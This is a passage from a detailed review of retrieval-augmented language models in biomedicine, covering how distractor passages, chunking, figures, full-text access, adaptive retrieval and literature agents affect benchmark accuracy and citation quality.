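| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

Qwen2.5-72B is about the size of Llama-3.1-70B, but relevant abstracts did not improve its accuracy with any of the four retrievers. Llama's accuracy rose by 25 points with the same abstracts, so many of them contained the needed information and Qwen failed to use it. The language model that judged relevance may still have accepted some abstracts that lacked the answer.

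With the unrelated documents added, all five models scored lower than with no passages, by 7 to 17 points depending on the retriever. A difference of 3 or 4 points on 100 questions could easily be chance, but a drop in all 20 combinations of model and retriever is unlikely to be chance.

This was a harsh test, because a working retriever seldom returns 20 irrelevant documents. Long prompts don't always reduce accuracy this much. Each MIRAGE prompt contained 32 passages, many of which must have been irrelevant, and GPT-4 still gained 31 points on PubMedQA. Some of the difference may be because the models in MIRAGE reasoned before answering, whereas Nourbakhsh and colleagues capped each response at 300 word-pieces.

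Models also differ in how much text they can handle. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages from one to 50, Mistral-7B's multiple-choice accuracy fell steadily after three passages, to 51% with 50. Llama-3.1-8B did best with five passages, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B with 25 or more.

Even a one-sentence distractor can lower accuracy. *EXCISE* (2026) describes a test that adds to each of 1,273 medical exam questions a sentence that leans towards a wrong option. Two reviewers checked 100 of these sentences, and neither thought that any of them changed the right answer. Accuracy was 3.5 to 6.1 points lower when the sentence leaned towards a carefully chosen wrong option than when it leaned towards a random one. It fell by a similar amount again when the wording was also carefully chosen.

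So a passage on a closely related topic can mislead a model more than an obviously irrelevant one. In molecular biology, an example is an abstract about MAP3K7 when the question is about MAP3K3. The distracting sentences in *EXCISE* were part of the question, though, and a model may be less easily misled by a passage that has its own title and source.

### Curated facts and worked examples

If irrelevant text in passages lowers accuracy, very clean passages should help, and they did in one test from research biology. Joy and Su (2026), in *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, took facts from databases maintained by experts instead of searching the literature. Their system, BTE-RAG, looks up the drug and the disease named in a question, queries a service that covers 61 biomedical sources for genes linked to either, and adds each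 link to the prompt as a short statement, such as "drug X inhibits gene Y".

The main test had 798 questions about which gene matters most in how a given drug treats a given disease. Adding the retrieved facts to the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.8% and that of the larger GPT-4o from 69.8% to 78.6%. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 18.8 points to 2.8.

The conditions favoured retrieval. Joy and Su supplied the database identifiers of the drugs and diseases, so the search could not misidentify them by name. The search was also limited to genes, so every statement it returned was at least of the right kind. The questions came from a curated database of drug mechanisms, and other databases of drug targets can come close to an answer key for such questions.

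When the question instead gave a disease and a biological process and asked for a drug, overall accuracy on 842 questions did not change. This may be partly because several drugs can treat a disease through the same process, but the answer key lists only one of them.

The broadest positive result comes from Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*. They tested five models on 11 datasets covering five tasks: extracting facts from sentences, predicting links between things such as drugs and genes, classifying text, answering questions, and judging whether one statement follows from another. Retrieval helped in most cases. For example, it raised MedLLaMA-13B's score for extracting drug side effects from 12.2 to 34.6 out of 100.

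However, the retrieved texts were solved examples from each dataset's training portion, not literature, and were chosen for their similarity to the current case. This works well for tasks whose answers have a fixed form, but badly for exam questions, because the answer to one rarely contains the answer to another. On MedMCQA, four of the five models scored lower with retrieval, and Phi-4 fell from 66.2 to 35.5 at best.

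Li, Zhan and colleagues also ran four robustness tests. They removed the labels from the examples, replaced some or all of the labels with wrong ones, took the examples from other tasks, and checked whether a model could tell that an example was misleading it. For Qwen2.5-32B on side effects, the results of the first two were:

| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.8 |
| With correct labels | 45.7 |
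| With all labels wrong | 40.0 |
| With labels removed | 14.4 |

Examples with only wrong labels still produced far better results than no examples. They must have helped mainly by showing the model what an answer should look like, which an abstract in a prompt does not do. Wrong labels did more harm on other tasks. They lowered another model's score from 74.7 to zero when the task was to classify notes on patients' social circumstances. The models also recognised misleading examples less than 30% of the time on seven of eight datasets.

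### Clinical gains and losses

Clinical studies tend to use a small, well-matched collection, usually a set of guidelines. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 449 questions like those in cardiology board exams. The passages came from 123 guideline and textbook documents. The questions are behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. All 14 models were more accurate with the retrieved passages, and the improvement was statistically significant for nine of them.

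Retrieved passages helped the weakest model most, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from about 25% to 57.5%. DeepSeek R1, the strongest, rose from 86.9% to 88.1%, which could be chance. Llama tended to choose option "A" without passages but not with them, so some of its 33-point gain is not due to the cardiology in the passages.

Strong models can still gain from retrieval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4 points below GPT-4o without retrieved passages and one point above it with them, at 86.0%. *MRAG* (2026), a medical benchmark in English and Chinese, found that larger models benefited more from retrieval than smaller ones. A stronger model may gain fewer points yet correct a larger share of its errors, because it has fewer errors to correct.

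Retrieval can also reduce hallucinations. For *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (2025), Wada and colleagues wrote 100 fictional consultations about the dyes that patients receive before a scan. A Llama model small enough to run inside a hospital hallucinated in 8% of its replies without retrieval and in none with it, though zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A radiologist who didn't know which model wrote each reply ranked the Llama model an average of 1.3 places higher out of five with retrieval, but still preferred GPT-4o mini, which had no retrieval. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (2026), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues cite another retrieval system that cut hallucinations by more than 40% on public-health questions.

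They cite *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) as a counterexample. The questions were about which dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a heart infection, and the passages came from the guideline that defined the right answers. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without the passages, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with them.

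This is weak evidence of harm. The test had only 28 true-or-false questions, neither decline was statistically significant, and the scores without passages came from an earlier study. Adding the sentence "You are an experienced dentist" to the prompt turned Gemini's decline into a gain. The study does show that a perfectly matched source brought no clear benefit to any of the three models.

Retrieved passages can also disrupt the format of a model's output without misleading it about any fact. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write artificial cancer records in a strict format. When the prompt included PubMed text, one model's share of valid records rose by 12.5 points, a second model's did not change, and the third model's output collapsed. Challa and colleagues suggest that a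 model that follows instructions poorly can lose the required format when the prompt contains a lot of other text.

### Facts newer than the training text

Passages should help most when the answer was not in the model's training data, as with the recent papers on LENG8. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that 38 models did consistently worse on clinical cases dated after the models' training ended.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 questions about points on which a clinical guideline had changed. Accuracy fell gradually as the updated guidelines became more recent, without dropping sharply at the date a model's training text ended. They suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text than older ones, which other authors have had years to cite. A model can therefore be less accurate about a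 recent finding even when its training text includes that finding.

Guan and colleagues then gave two models access to search tools. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with ToolUniverse, a library of scientific tools, but fell to 76.6% with the research agent Biomni. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one percentage point in either direction. In one failure they examined, the search found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly.

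The tools helped more with questions about what a superseded guideline used to recommend. GPT-5 answered 37.7% of those correctly alone and 51.9% with ToolUniverse. Effects of a few points call for caution because GPT-5 without tools scored 70.7% on the same questions in another part of the study, where Guan and colleagues also shuffled the answer options.

*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) describes a simpler experiment with 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. Adding one abstract, the top result of a PubMed search, to the prompt raised the F1 scores of five models by 3 to 16 points. The best score with the abstract was only 42 out of 100. A single abstract may predate the change, or report one trial when the accepted answer rests on many, so the experiment probably understates how much a careful search could improve the scores.

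The newest test in research biology is *BioStudyBench*, by Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026). Its 25 tasks come from studies that first appeared between July and September 2026, after all eight models had finished training. Each model had to reach the published finding by analysing public data. With access to data and tools, pass rates were on average 47 percentage points higher than without, and the best model passed 94.7% of the tasks.

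That 47-point effect is the largest from outside information in any of these tests, and it combines the effects of data, analysis software and background reading. Little of it can come from reading the answer, because the literature tools returned only papers from before each model's cutoff to prevent agents from looking up the result.

A direct test would ask a model about findings from such recent papers, with and without the paper in the prompt. None of these studies does this for research biology. A recent source may also contain facts that aren't new. *BioPulse-QA* (2026), whose questions come from documents released after 2023, warns that the same ideas may have appeared in older text.

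Rare facts pose a similar problem, since a model may have seen them once or not at all in training. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), retrieval improved answers to questions drawn from published case reports of unusual patients whom standard guidelines don't cover.

### Retrieving only when needed

If passages help on some questions and hurt on others, a system could search only when the model is unsure. The usual method has the model answer first without passages and records the probability that it gives each option. The gap between the top two is the margin:

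margin = P(first choice) − P(second choice)

If the margin is above a set threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise the system searches and asks again with passages in the prompt.

She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested this in November 2026 on three sets of 500 medical questions. They measured how well the margin separates right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a larger margin than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For Qwen2.5-32B, the results were:

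| Question set | Without passages | With passages | Change | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist) | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 0.51 |

The margin, a signal of the model's confidence, was informative where passages made little difference but useless where they helped. Four other signals, including the model's own rating of its certainty, did no better on a sample of the specialist questions. The researchers conclude that it's safer to search every time unless someone has checked the confidence signal on the kind of question being asked.

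The published counts of repaired and harmed answers suggest that the gain on MedXpertQA's specialist questions was large because there were three times as many errors to repair as on MedQA. Passages repaired a similar share of the wrong answers on both tests, about 16% on MedQA and 15% on MedXpertQA. They also made more of the right answers wrong on MedXpertQA, 18% compared with 5% on MedQA. These rates are approximate, because the published counts don't quite add up to the changes in accuracy. The passages were also old exam questions rather than literature.

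Chance also partly explains why the margin fails on specialist questions. Each question has ten options, so a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer will get about a tenth of those guesses right. At 14.8% accuracy, nearly two thirds of the right answers could be lucky guesses, which no measure of confidence can identify.

Guessing can't explain all the weak certainty signals, because She and colleagues also found them in stronger models. They asked five 2026 models to rate their own certainty. On the specialist questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41% right with an AUROC of 0.41, and Qwen3.7-Plus got 57.5% right with an AUROC of 0.61. Two of the five also had poor signals on the easy questions, although a model that gets 96% of 200 questions right makes only eight errors, which is few for estimating an AUROC. She and colleagues don't report how much passages helped these five models,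 so their advice to search every time rests on results from a single older model. That advice would be bad for a model like Mistral-7B, which lost up to 7 points with passages.

Other methods look inside the model for a better signal of when to search. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that decides at every step of a model's reasoning whether to search. On four sets of medical questions, it was as accurate as searching at every step and needed fewer searches. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, distinguish two kinds of doubt in general questions. Their system searches when the model lacks knowledge and has it reason for longer when its knowledge is ambiguous or conflicting.

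The decision to retrieve can also depend on the kind of question rather than on confidence. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) reports on models that check biomedical claims against PubMed. Abstracts helped with claims from PubMedQA and SciFact, which come from research papers, and hurt with claims from two sets about public health. For one group of models, macro F1 was 0.55 without passages and 0.39 when the system always searched. Searching only for the two research sets would have given 0.57. That figure was calculated after the results showed which sets benefited, and a working system would have to recognise the kind of claim by itself.

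## Finding the right passage in the biomedical literature

Whether passages improve a model's answer depends largely on what the search returns. A search can miss the answer even when the collection contains it, and several features of biomedical writing make this likely.

### What makes biomedical text hard to search

Most papers on the gene TP53 call its protein p53. BM25 treats these as two unrelated words, so a search for one misses passages that contain only the other. The opposite problem arises when genes share a name. PSA usually means prostate-specific antigen, but it is also an alias for the enzyme puromycin-sensitive aminopeptidase. A biologist who searches for the enzyme as "PSA" will mostly get papers about prostate cancer.

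A language model can reduce the first problem by writing several queries with different names. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a European Molecular Biology Laboratory search system for AI agents. The system turns each question into up to seven queries for Europe PMC, a large free database of life-science papers. A query can target a single field, such as gene or organism, which also helps with shared names. The paper cites recent studies in which BM25 matched or beat learned similarity when a capable model wrote the queries.

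Many findings hold only for a particular species, tissue or dose. Thalidomide causes severe limb defects in human and rabbit embryos but not normally in mice. The gene NOTCH1 drives some leukaemias but suppresses tumours in skin. Aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping at low doses but reduces inflammation only at higher doses. A mouse study and a rabbit study of thalidomide may share nearly all their vocabulary, so a retriever can easily rank the wrong one first.

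Negative results cause a similar problem. "Loss of the gene changed cell growth" and "Loss of the gene did not change cell growth" have opposite meanings, but BM25 gives them almost the same score because "did" and "not" are so common that it gives them little weight. Learned similarity has trouble with negation too. *Beyond text* cites a medical retriever that compares texts word by word, because compressing a whole passage into one vector often obscures a "not".

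Abstracts can omit or overstate what a paper shows. Suppose an abstract reports that a compound kills tumour cells, but the full text adds that the dose required also killed healthy cells. A system that searches only abstracts would make the compound look more promising than it is.

Some results appear only in a figure. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures. Removing a component called invariant point attention had only a modest effect on the program's accuracy, although many researchers considered the component key to its success. The text of the AlphaFold2 paper doesn't mention this result, so readers have to work it out from one panel of a figure.

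### Cutting a result off from its conditions

Suppose a paper contains these six sentences and a program cuts it after every second one:

| Passage | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | We used mice without T cells. Each received 50 mg/kg of compound B daily. |
| 2 | Tumours shrank by half within three weeks. Survival also improved. |
| 3 | We repeated the experiment in mice with normal immune systems. Tumour size did not change. |

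A biologist asks whether compound B shrinks tumours. Passage 2 gives the main result but not the compound, species or dose, so BM25 may rank it below passage 1, which names the compound but gives no result. If the prompt includes only passage 2, it doesn't show that the result comes from mice without T cells. It also leaves out passage 3, which suggests that the compound would do little in an animal with a normal immune system.

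Overlapping neighbouring passages helps when an experimental condition is a sentence or two away from the result. But papers often give the species and dose only once, in a methods section several pages earlier. Adding the paper's title and the section heading to each passage restores some of this context.

Ahuja, Kacprowski and Shiasi Sardoabi (2026), in *Configurable Semantic Chunking for Biomedical Information Extraction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what better cutting can achieve. They started from BioMedRAG, a system that extracts facts such as "aspirin inhibits prostaglandin" from single sentences. BioMedRAG cuts every sentence into pieces of five words, which can split a chemical name like "alpha-ketoglutarate" in two. Ahuja and colleagues added pieces that keep names whole, and others that contain a complete statement: two entities and the word that relates them, plus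 three words on either side to catch a "does not" or a "may". The rest of the system stayed the same. F1, which combines precision and recall, changed as follows:

| Test set | Task | Five-word pieces | New pieces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM-CIHT | general biomedical relations | 74.2 | 82.6 | +8.4 |
| DDI | drug interactions | 78.2 | 79.2 | +1.0 |
| ChemProt | chemicals and proteins | 87.4 | 86.6 | −0.8 |
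| ADE | side effects, yes or no | 88.8 | 87.3 | −1.5 |

The 8.4-point gain overstates the benefit of keeping statements whole. When Ahuja and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, keeping names intact added 1.9 points and keeping statements whole added only 0.2. The other 6.3 came from ranking rules, such as preferring statements that a drug treats a disease over statements that two things occur together. The researchers tuned these rules on other parts of GM-CIHT, so the rules may work less well on other data. With three worked examples in the prompt instead of one, the advantage over five-word pieces shrank to 2.1 points. BioMedRAG's developers had reported an F1 of 81.4 with five-word pieces, so the score of 74.2 may be an unusually weak baseline.

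One suggested explanation for ChemProt's worse results is that its sentences mention many chemicals and proteins close together. A piece of text that keeps "compound X inhibits protein A and protein B" whole contains two relations, which the model can confuse.

All four tests use single sentences, so they don't measure what is lost when the species or dose is given elsewhere in the paper. Longer passages might include such details. *Beyond text* tested this approach on 290 BioASQ questions that ask for a short summary, with Llama-3.1-8B writing the answers. With eight passages of up to 1,500 characters in the prompt, ROUGE-L was 26.2 out of 100. It fell to 22.1 when the system replaced passages with the sections they came from, supplied as four extracts of up to 2,500 characters.

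The researchers attribute the drop to irrelevant text around the useful passages. But the model also received half as many extracts, which matters when a summary has to combine several papers. Scoring by word overlap may also give no credit for the extra context, because an answer that adds "in mice without T cells" scores no higher if the reference answer omits that condition.

*ViroBioTree* stores evidence about viral proteins as linked records instead of cutting text into pieces. A record for part of a protein, such as the region of the coronavirus spike that binds to human cells, is linked to the whole protein and to the part's position in the sequence. In a test with five tasks of each kind, it found more of the expected kinds of evidence than ordinary vector search when the task was to explain a structure, gather evidence or detect a conflict. When the task was to describe a protein's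 function, it found 51% of the expected kinds, while a standard method that searches small pieces of text and returns the larger block around them found 63%.

Five tasks are too few to establish any of these differences. The score measures only whether a record is of the expected type, so it shows little about whether the evidence is correct. The records come from databases and another model's predictions, so the result may not apply to papers.

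### Figures, tables and supplements

*Beyond text* also tested whether figures can help find relevant passages. The system looks for figures that match the question, using images and captions, then raises the rank of passages from the same papers. The collection held 29,532 papers, with 1.1 million passages and 82,369 figures.

| Search method | Relevant papers in top ten | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
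| Learned similarity | 69.3% | 24.5 |
| With BM25 added | 73.2% | 25.6 |
| With re-ranking added | 79.9% | 26.2 |
| With figures used to adjust ranks | 79.9% | 26.2 |
| With captions in the prompt as well | 79.9% | 26.8 |

Using figures to adjust the ranks brought no additional relevant papers into the top ten and did not improve the answers. Re-ranking improved the search much more. Putting three captions in the prompt raised ROUGE-L by about half a point, which is too little to show that the answers were more accurate. The model that wrote the answers received only the first 180 characters of each caption, not the figures themselves, so it could not use numbers that can only be read off a graph. *Beyond text* nevertheless presents the result as evidence that figures are an underused source.

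Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, tested whether models can read the figures themselves. Biologists wrote 101 questions that only a particular figure can answer, and 100 more about tables. Each question comes in three versions. In the easiest, the model receives the image. In the next, it receives the whole paper and must pick out the right figure or table. In the hardest, it receives only the question and must find the paper too. The best scores on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard in early 2026 were:

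| What the model receives | Figures | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 66.3% | 95.0% |
| The whole paper | 64.4% | 88.0% |
| Only the question | 42.6% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, scored highest on all three figure tests. Its score fell by only 2 points when it had to pick the right figure out of a paper, but by another 22 when it also had to find the paper. The scores don't show how often it failed to find the paper and how often it found the paper but couldn't open the figure.

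Supplementary files were even harder to use. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version, scored highest on both kinds of material, with 85.1% on questions about the main text of papers and 36.8% on questions about supplements. Laurent and colleagues suspect the supplementary score was low largely because the files vary in type and can be spreadsheets, PDFs, images or plain data files. Methods details and secondary results often appear only in supplements.

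### Abstracts, full text and paywalls

Europe PMC holds 40.7 million PubMed abstracts but only 11.9 million full papers. When the EMBL system finds a paper without open full text, it can give the language model only the abstract.

The best evidence that full text matters comes from LitQA2, a 2024 set of narrow questions about research papers. Its authors designed the questions so that the abstract alone doesn't contain the answer. LitQA2 was originally multiple choice, but *EMBL AI Librarian* removed the options and tested GPT-5.4 on the 91 questions whose source paper was available in full:

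| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no retrieval | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 70.3% | 22.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with the EMBL system | 78.9% | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 34.1% | 50.5% | 15.4% |

The 61-point gain from the EMBL system is far larger than the gains on PubMedQA and BioASQ, and its test questions come from research biology. The gain shows that a strong 2026 model knows few of the details needed to answer them but can use those details when it has the text. Because every test question was written to need full text, the result doesn't show how often biologists' questions need it. No one tested GPT-5.4 with abstracts alone.

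The advantage over web search is less certain. It is about eight questions out of 91, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two systems differed on 16 or fewer.

Leaving out questions about papers without full text also removed the effect of paywalls from the results. If half of the questions had been about papers with only an abstract available, and GPT-5.4 had done no better on those than with no retrieval, its accuracy would have been about 48% instead of 79%. The actual loss in accuracy depends on how many of the relevant papers in a field are open access. A biologist whose institution pays for journals may be able to read papers that the AI tool can't.

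### How a literature agent works

The systems described so far in this section mostly search once. A literature agent can use what it reads to decide what to search for next. ProClaim, an agent that checks claims such as "protein A activates protein B", works like this:

1. It searches PubMed and Semantic Scholar, another database of papers, for evidence about the claim.
2. A language model reads the full papers it found and extracts the facts that bear on the claim.
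3. The model labels each fact according to what it implies about the claim.
4. A separate classifier judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, the agent returns to step 1.
5. The agent answers that the literature supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it uncertain.

The EMBL system can do the search in step 1. Its seven queries return up to 350 papers. It splits the full texts into paragraphs, ranks them against the original question with BM25, and keeps the abstract and up to 15 paragraphs of each paper. A language model then reads numbered sentences and lists the numbers of the relevant ones, and the program copies those sentences. *EMBL AI Librarian* gives speed and cost as the reasons for using numbers. Using numbers also prevents the model from changing the wording of the evidence.

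PaperQA2, from the research organisation FutureHouse, made such agents well known in biology in 2024. In *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks*, its developers, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), reported that it outperformed scientists at answering hard questions, writing review articles and finding contradictions in the literature. They designed it for accuracy without regard to cost or speed.

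Later tests gave PaperQA2 to other models as a tool. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares an AI model for programming with similar models on LAB-Bench, the collection of biology tests that includes LitQA2. With PaperQA2, LitQA2 was the only test in the comparison on which the models did not score below human experts. But the tool's collection had been filled with the papers that the questions were about, which makes finding the right one much easier than searching all of PubMed. The research institute Ai2 has a version of LitQA2 that tests finding papers separately from answering questions, by scoring only how highly an agent ranks the papers likely to contain the answer.

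PaperQA3 followed in February 2026. It can search more than 150 million papers and patents, and the agent decides when to open a figure, because irrelevant figures can confuse the model. The agent can also inspect documents and choose when to stop searching, which PaperQA2 restricted. White and colleagues report accuracy 15% to 45% higher than PaperQA2's on four parts of LABBench2. Since the use of figures, the search procedure and the underlying model all changed, the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Edison Scientific developed both PaperQA3 and LABBench2. PaperQA3 also does the literature search for Kosmos, the company's research agent, but White and colleagues give no separate score for Kosmos.

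OpenScholar, which draws on 45 million papers, has a similar reputation for beating experts. *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*, in Times Higher Education, reports that more than 30,000 people have used the demo. But the small version, OpenScholar-8B, answered only a third of the LitQA2 questions correctly. Finding one detail in one paper is a different task from writing a review, which can be good without covering every relevant paper. The model's size may also have lowered its score, since it is far smaller than GPT-5.4.

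### Declining to answer

An agent that finds too little evidence should decline to answer. With the EMBL system, GPT-5.4 declined about four of the 91 LitQA2 questions and answered about 15 wrongly, so it declined only about a fifth of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Four other parts of LAB-Bench allow a comparison with human experts. They cover looking things up in databases, planning the cloning of DNA, handling genetic sequences and finding faults in laboratory protocols. *EMBL AI Librarian* gives these averages:

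| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 35.2% | 35.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o with the EMBL system | 35.3% | 29.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 50.5% | 35.4% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with the EMBL system | 54.6% | 38.1% | 7.3% |
| Human experts | 73.2% | 14.8% | 12.0% |

With literature in the prompt, the older GPT-4o declined more questions and gave fewer wrong answers, while its number of right answers stayed the same. GPT-5.4 declined fewer questions and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. The experts declined more often than GPT-5.4 did with literature, and they were wrong less than half as often.

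The scores with literature cover only the public part of the test, about 80% of it, while the other scores cover the whole test, so differences of a few points may be due to the different sets of questions. Most of GPT-5.4's gain came from sequence questions, where its accuracy rose by 11 points. Its accuracy on database questions fell slightly, probably because papers rarely contain the database entry the question asks about.

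### Does searching again solve the problem?

If the first search misses a paper, an agent can try other words. The clearest evidence that this helps comes from a test of 419 claims about how proteins interact. For each claim, experts had already judged what the literature shows. *EMBL AI Librarian* compares ProClaim with a simpler system that makes a single decision on the evidence it is given. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and these are the shares of claims on which they agreed with the experts:

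| Source of evidence | Single decision | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed and Semantic Scholar | 51% | 75% |
| The EMBL system | 66% | 80% |

ProClaim did better than the single decision with both sources, but repeated search is only one of the differences between them. ProClaim also extracts and labels facts before reaching a verdict, which could help even if it searched only once. The better search system raised the single decision's score by 15 points and ProClaim's by 5, so ProClaim's loop seems to partly compensate for poor search.

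Repeated searching helps only if the agent detects that something is missing, and an agent that already has four relevant papers gets no signal that a fifth exists. The 15 wrong answers on LitQA2 suggest that GPT-5.4 often stops too early, though some of those errors may come from misreading the right paper, which more searching wouldn't fix. Even the best search in *Beyond text* left a fifth of the relevant papers out of its top ten, in a collection less than a thousandth the size of PubMed.

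More searching can also bring in distractors and conflicting documents, as happened in the guideline test by Guan and colleagues.

Many tools that look like agents don't adapt their search. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Aaron Tay found that most academic "deep research" tools of the time, including Undermind Classic and Asta Paper Finder, followed fixed internal workflows. A fixed workflow makes results easier to reproduce.

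Two runs of an agent can return different papers because the language model may word its queries differently each time. *ViroBioTree* shows how much small changes in a query can matter, even though its search involves no chance. When the researchers cut a fifth of the words from their queries, the overlap between the old and new results fell to 0.34, where 1 means identical, so about four of the eight records per search stayed the same. Precision stayed at 100% because the new records were still of the expected type, so a benchmark that reports only precision would have missed the change.

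Europe PMC also adds papers continuously, so even an identical query may return something new next month. The EMBL system stores the query behind each piece of evidence, so a biologist can rerun it and see what has changed. But the model may still write different queries the next time it gets the same question.

An early mistake could also misdirect later searches. An agent misled by the name of LENG8 might search for immune papers, find some that mention the gene in passing and take them as confirmation. The EMBL system has some protection against this because it ranks every paragraph against the original question, whatever query found it. None of these studies measures how often this happens. Researchers could test for it by planting a misleading passage in the first set of results and counting how many later queries are based on it.

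## Where evidence is lost between search and answer

A final score doesn't show whether the search missed an important fact or the model had it in the prompt and left it out. To find out, someone has to check the passages, the citations and the answer separately.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for 200 medical questions. Half came from patients on an online consultation site and half from a question bank for the US medical licensing exam. None came from research biology. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question twice, once without passages and once with the 16 passages that MedCPT ranked highest, giving 800 answers.

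Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students and graduates rated the passages and citations, and nine residents and fellows rated the answers. The study first appeared in November 2025. A revision in December 2026 changed some of the numbers, the largest change being in the share of required facts that the passages contained, which rose from 33% to 41%.

### Must-have statements

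Every question has a reference answer from a physician or an exam expert. The method splits this answer into single facts and keeps those that a correct answer needs, called must-have statements. For example, a woman asks what could cause pain in her lower right abdomen. The reference answer lists nine possible causes, from appendicitis to endometriosis, and each is a must-have statement. A passage that mentions only ectopic pregnancy supports one of the nine.

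The experts checked whether any of the 16 passages supported a must-have statement, whether the model cited such a passage, and whether the answer included the fact. Three measures follow from this:

precision = relevant passages / all passages retrieved (or cited)

coverage = must-have statements that the passages support / all must-have statements

completeness = must-have statements in the answer / all must-have statements

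The experts also marked each statement in the answers as true or false, which gives a score for factuality.

A passage counts as relevant only if it supports a must-have statement. A passage about the right disease can still be irrelevant, so precision will be lower here than in a test that counts every on-topic passage as relevant. The experts applied the rule strictly. In one of their training examples, advice to limit sweets to once or twice a week did not support the statement that people with diabetes should avoid sweets.

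People had already labelled the must-have statements for the patients' questions, but Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to select them for the exam questions. GPT-4o may select the facts it tends to include in its own answers, which would raise its completeness score. This bias should affect both rounds about equally, so the difference between the rounds is more reliable than the scores themselves.

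### The losses in order

| Stage | What the experts measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Retrieved passages that were relevant | 21.8% |
| Search | Questions with no relevant passage among the 16 | 31% |
| Search | Must-have statements that the passages supported | 40.7% |
| Citation | Passages cited by GPT-4o that were relevant | 41.3% |
| Answer | GPT-4o answers with no factual error | 68% without passages, 62% with them |

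On average, 3.5 of the 16 passages for each question were relevant, but 62 questions had no relevant passages and the other 138 had about five each.

In the first version of the study, 37% of the exam questions had no relevant passage, compared with 25% of the patients' questions. Exam questions describe a patient at length, including details unrelated to the diagnosis, and the retriever turns all of it into one vector. MedCPT was trained on PubMed search queries, which are usually much shorter.

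Search can fail on short questions too. The collection included Wikipedia as well as PubMed, textbooks and guidelines. For the question "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", the search returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama then described the character.

GPT-4o's citations had a precision of 41.3%, compared with about 22% for passages picked at random. Some of the irrelevant citations were due to the search. For 62 questions, none of the 16 passages it returned was relevant, so any citation was irrelevant too. If GPT-4o cited as many passages per question for those 62 as for the rest, its precision on the rest was about 60%.

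Both models also failed to cite many of the relevant passages they received. In the first version of the study, GPT-4o cited about half of them and Llama about three in ten. Llama took 38% of its references from its own knowledge rather than from the passages, and the researchers could not find 77% of those anywhere. For GPT-4o, the figures were 10% and 13%.

The same version compares the factuality of statements according to what the model cited for them:

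| Source cited | GPT-4o statements that were true | Llama statements that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Reference from the model's own knowledge | 96.4% | 85.0% |

The experts only observed which citations appeared next to which statements, so their results don't prove that irrelevant passages made Llama's statements false. Llama may cite irrelevant passages mostly on hard questions, where it would have made more errors anyway. An "irrelevant" passage can also support a true statement that wasn't on the must-have list, which may be why GPT-4o's statements were nearly as accurate when they cited one.

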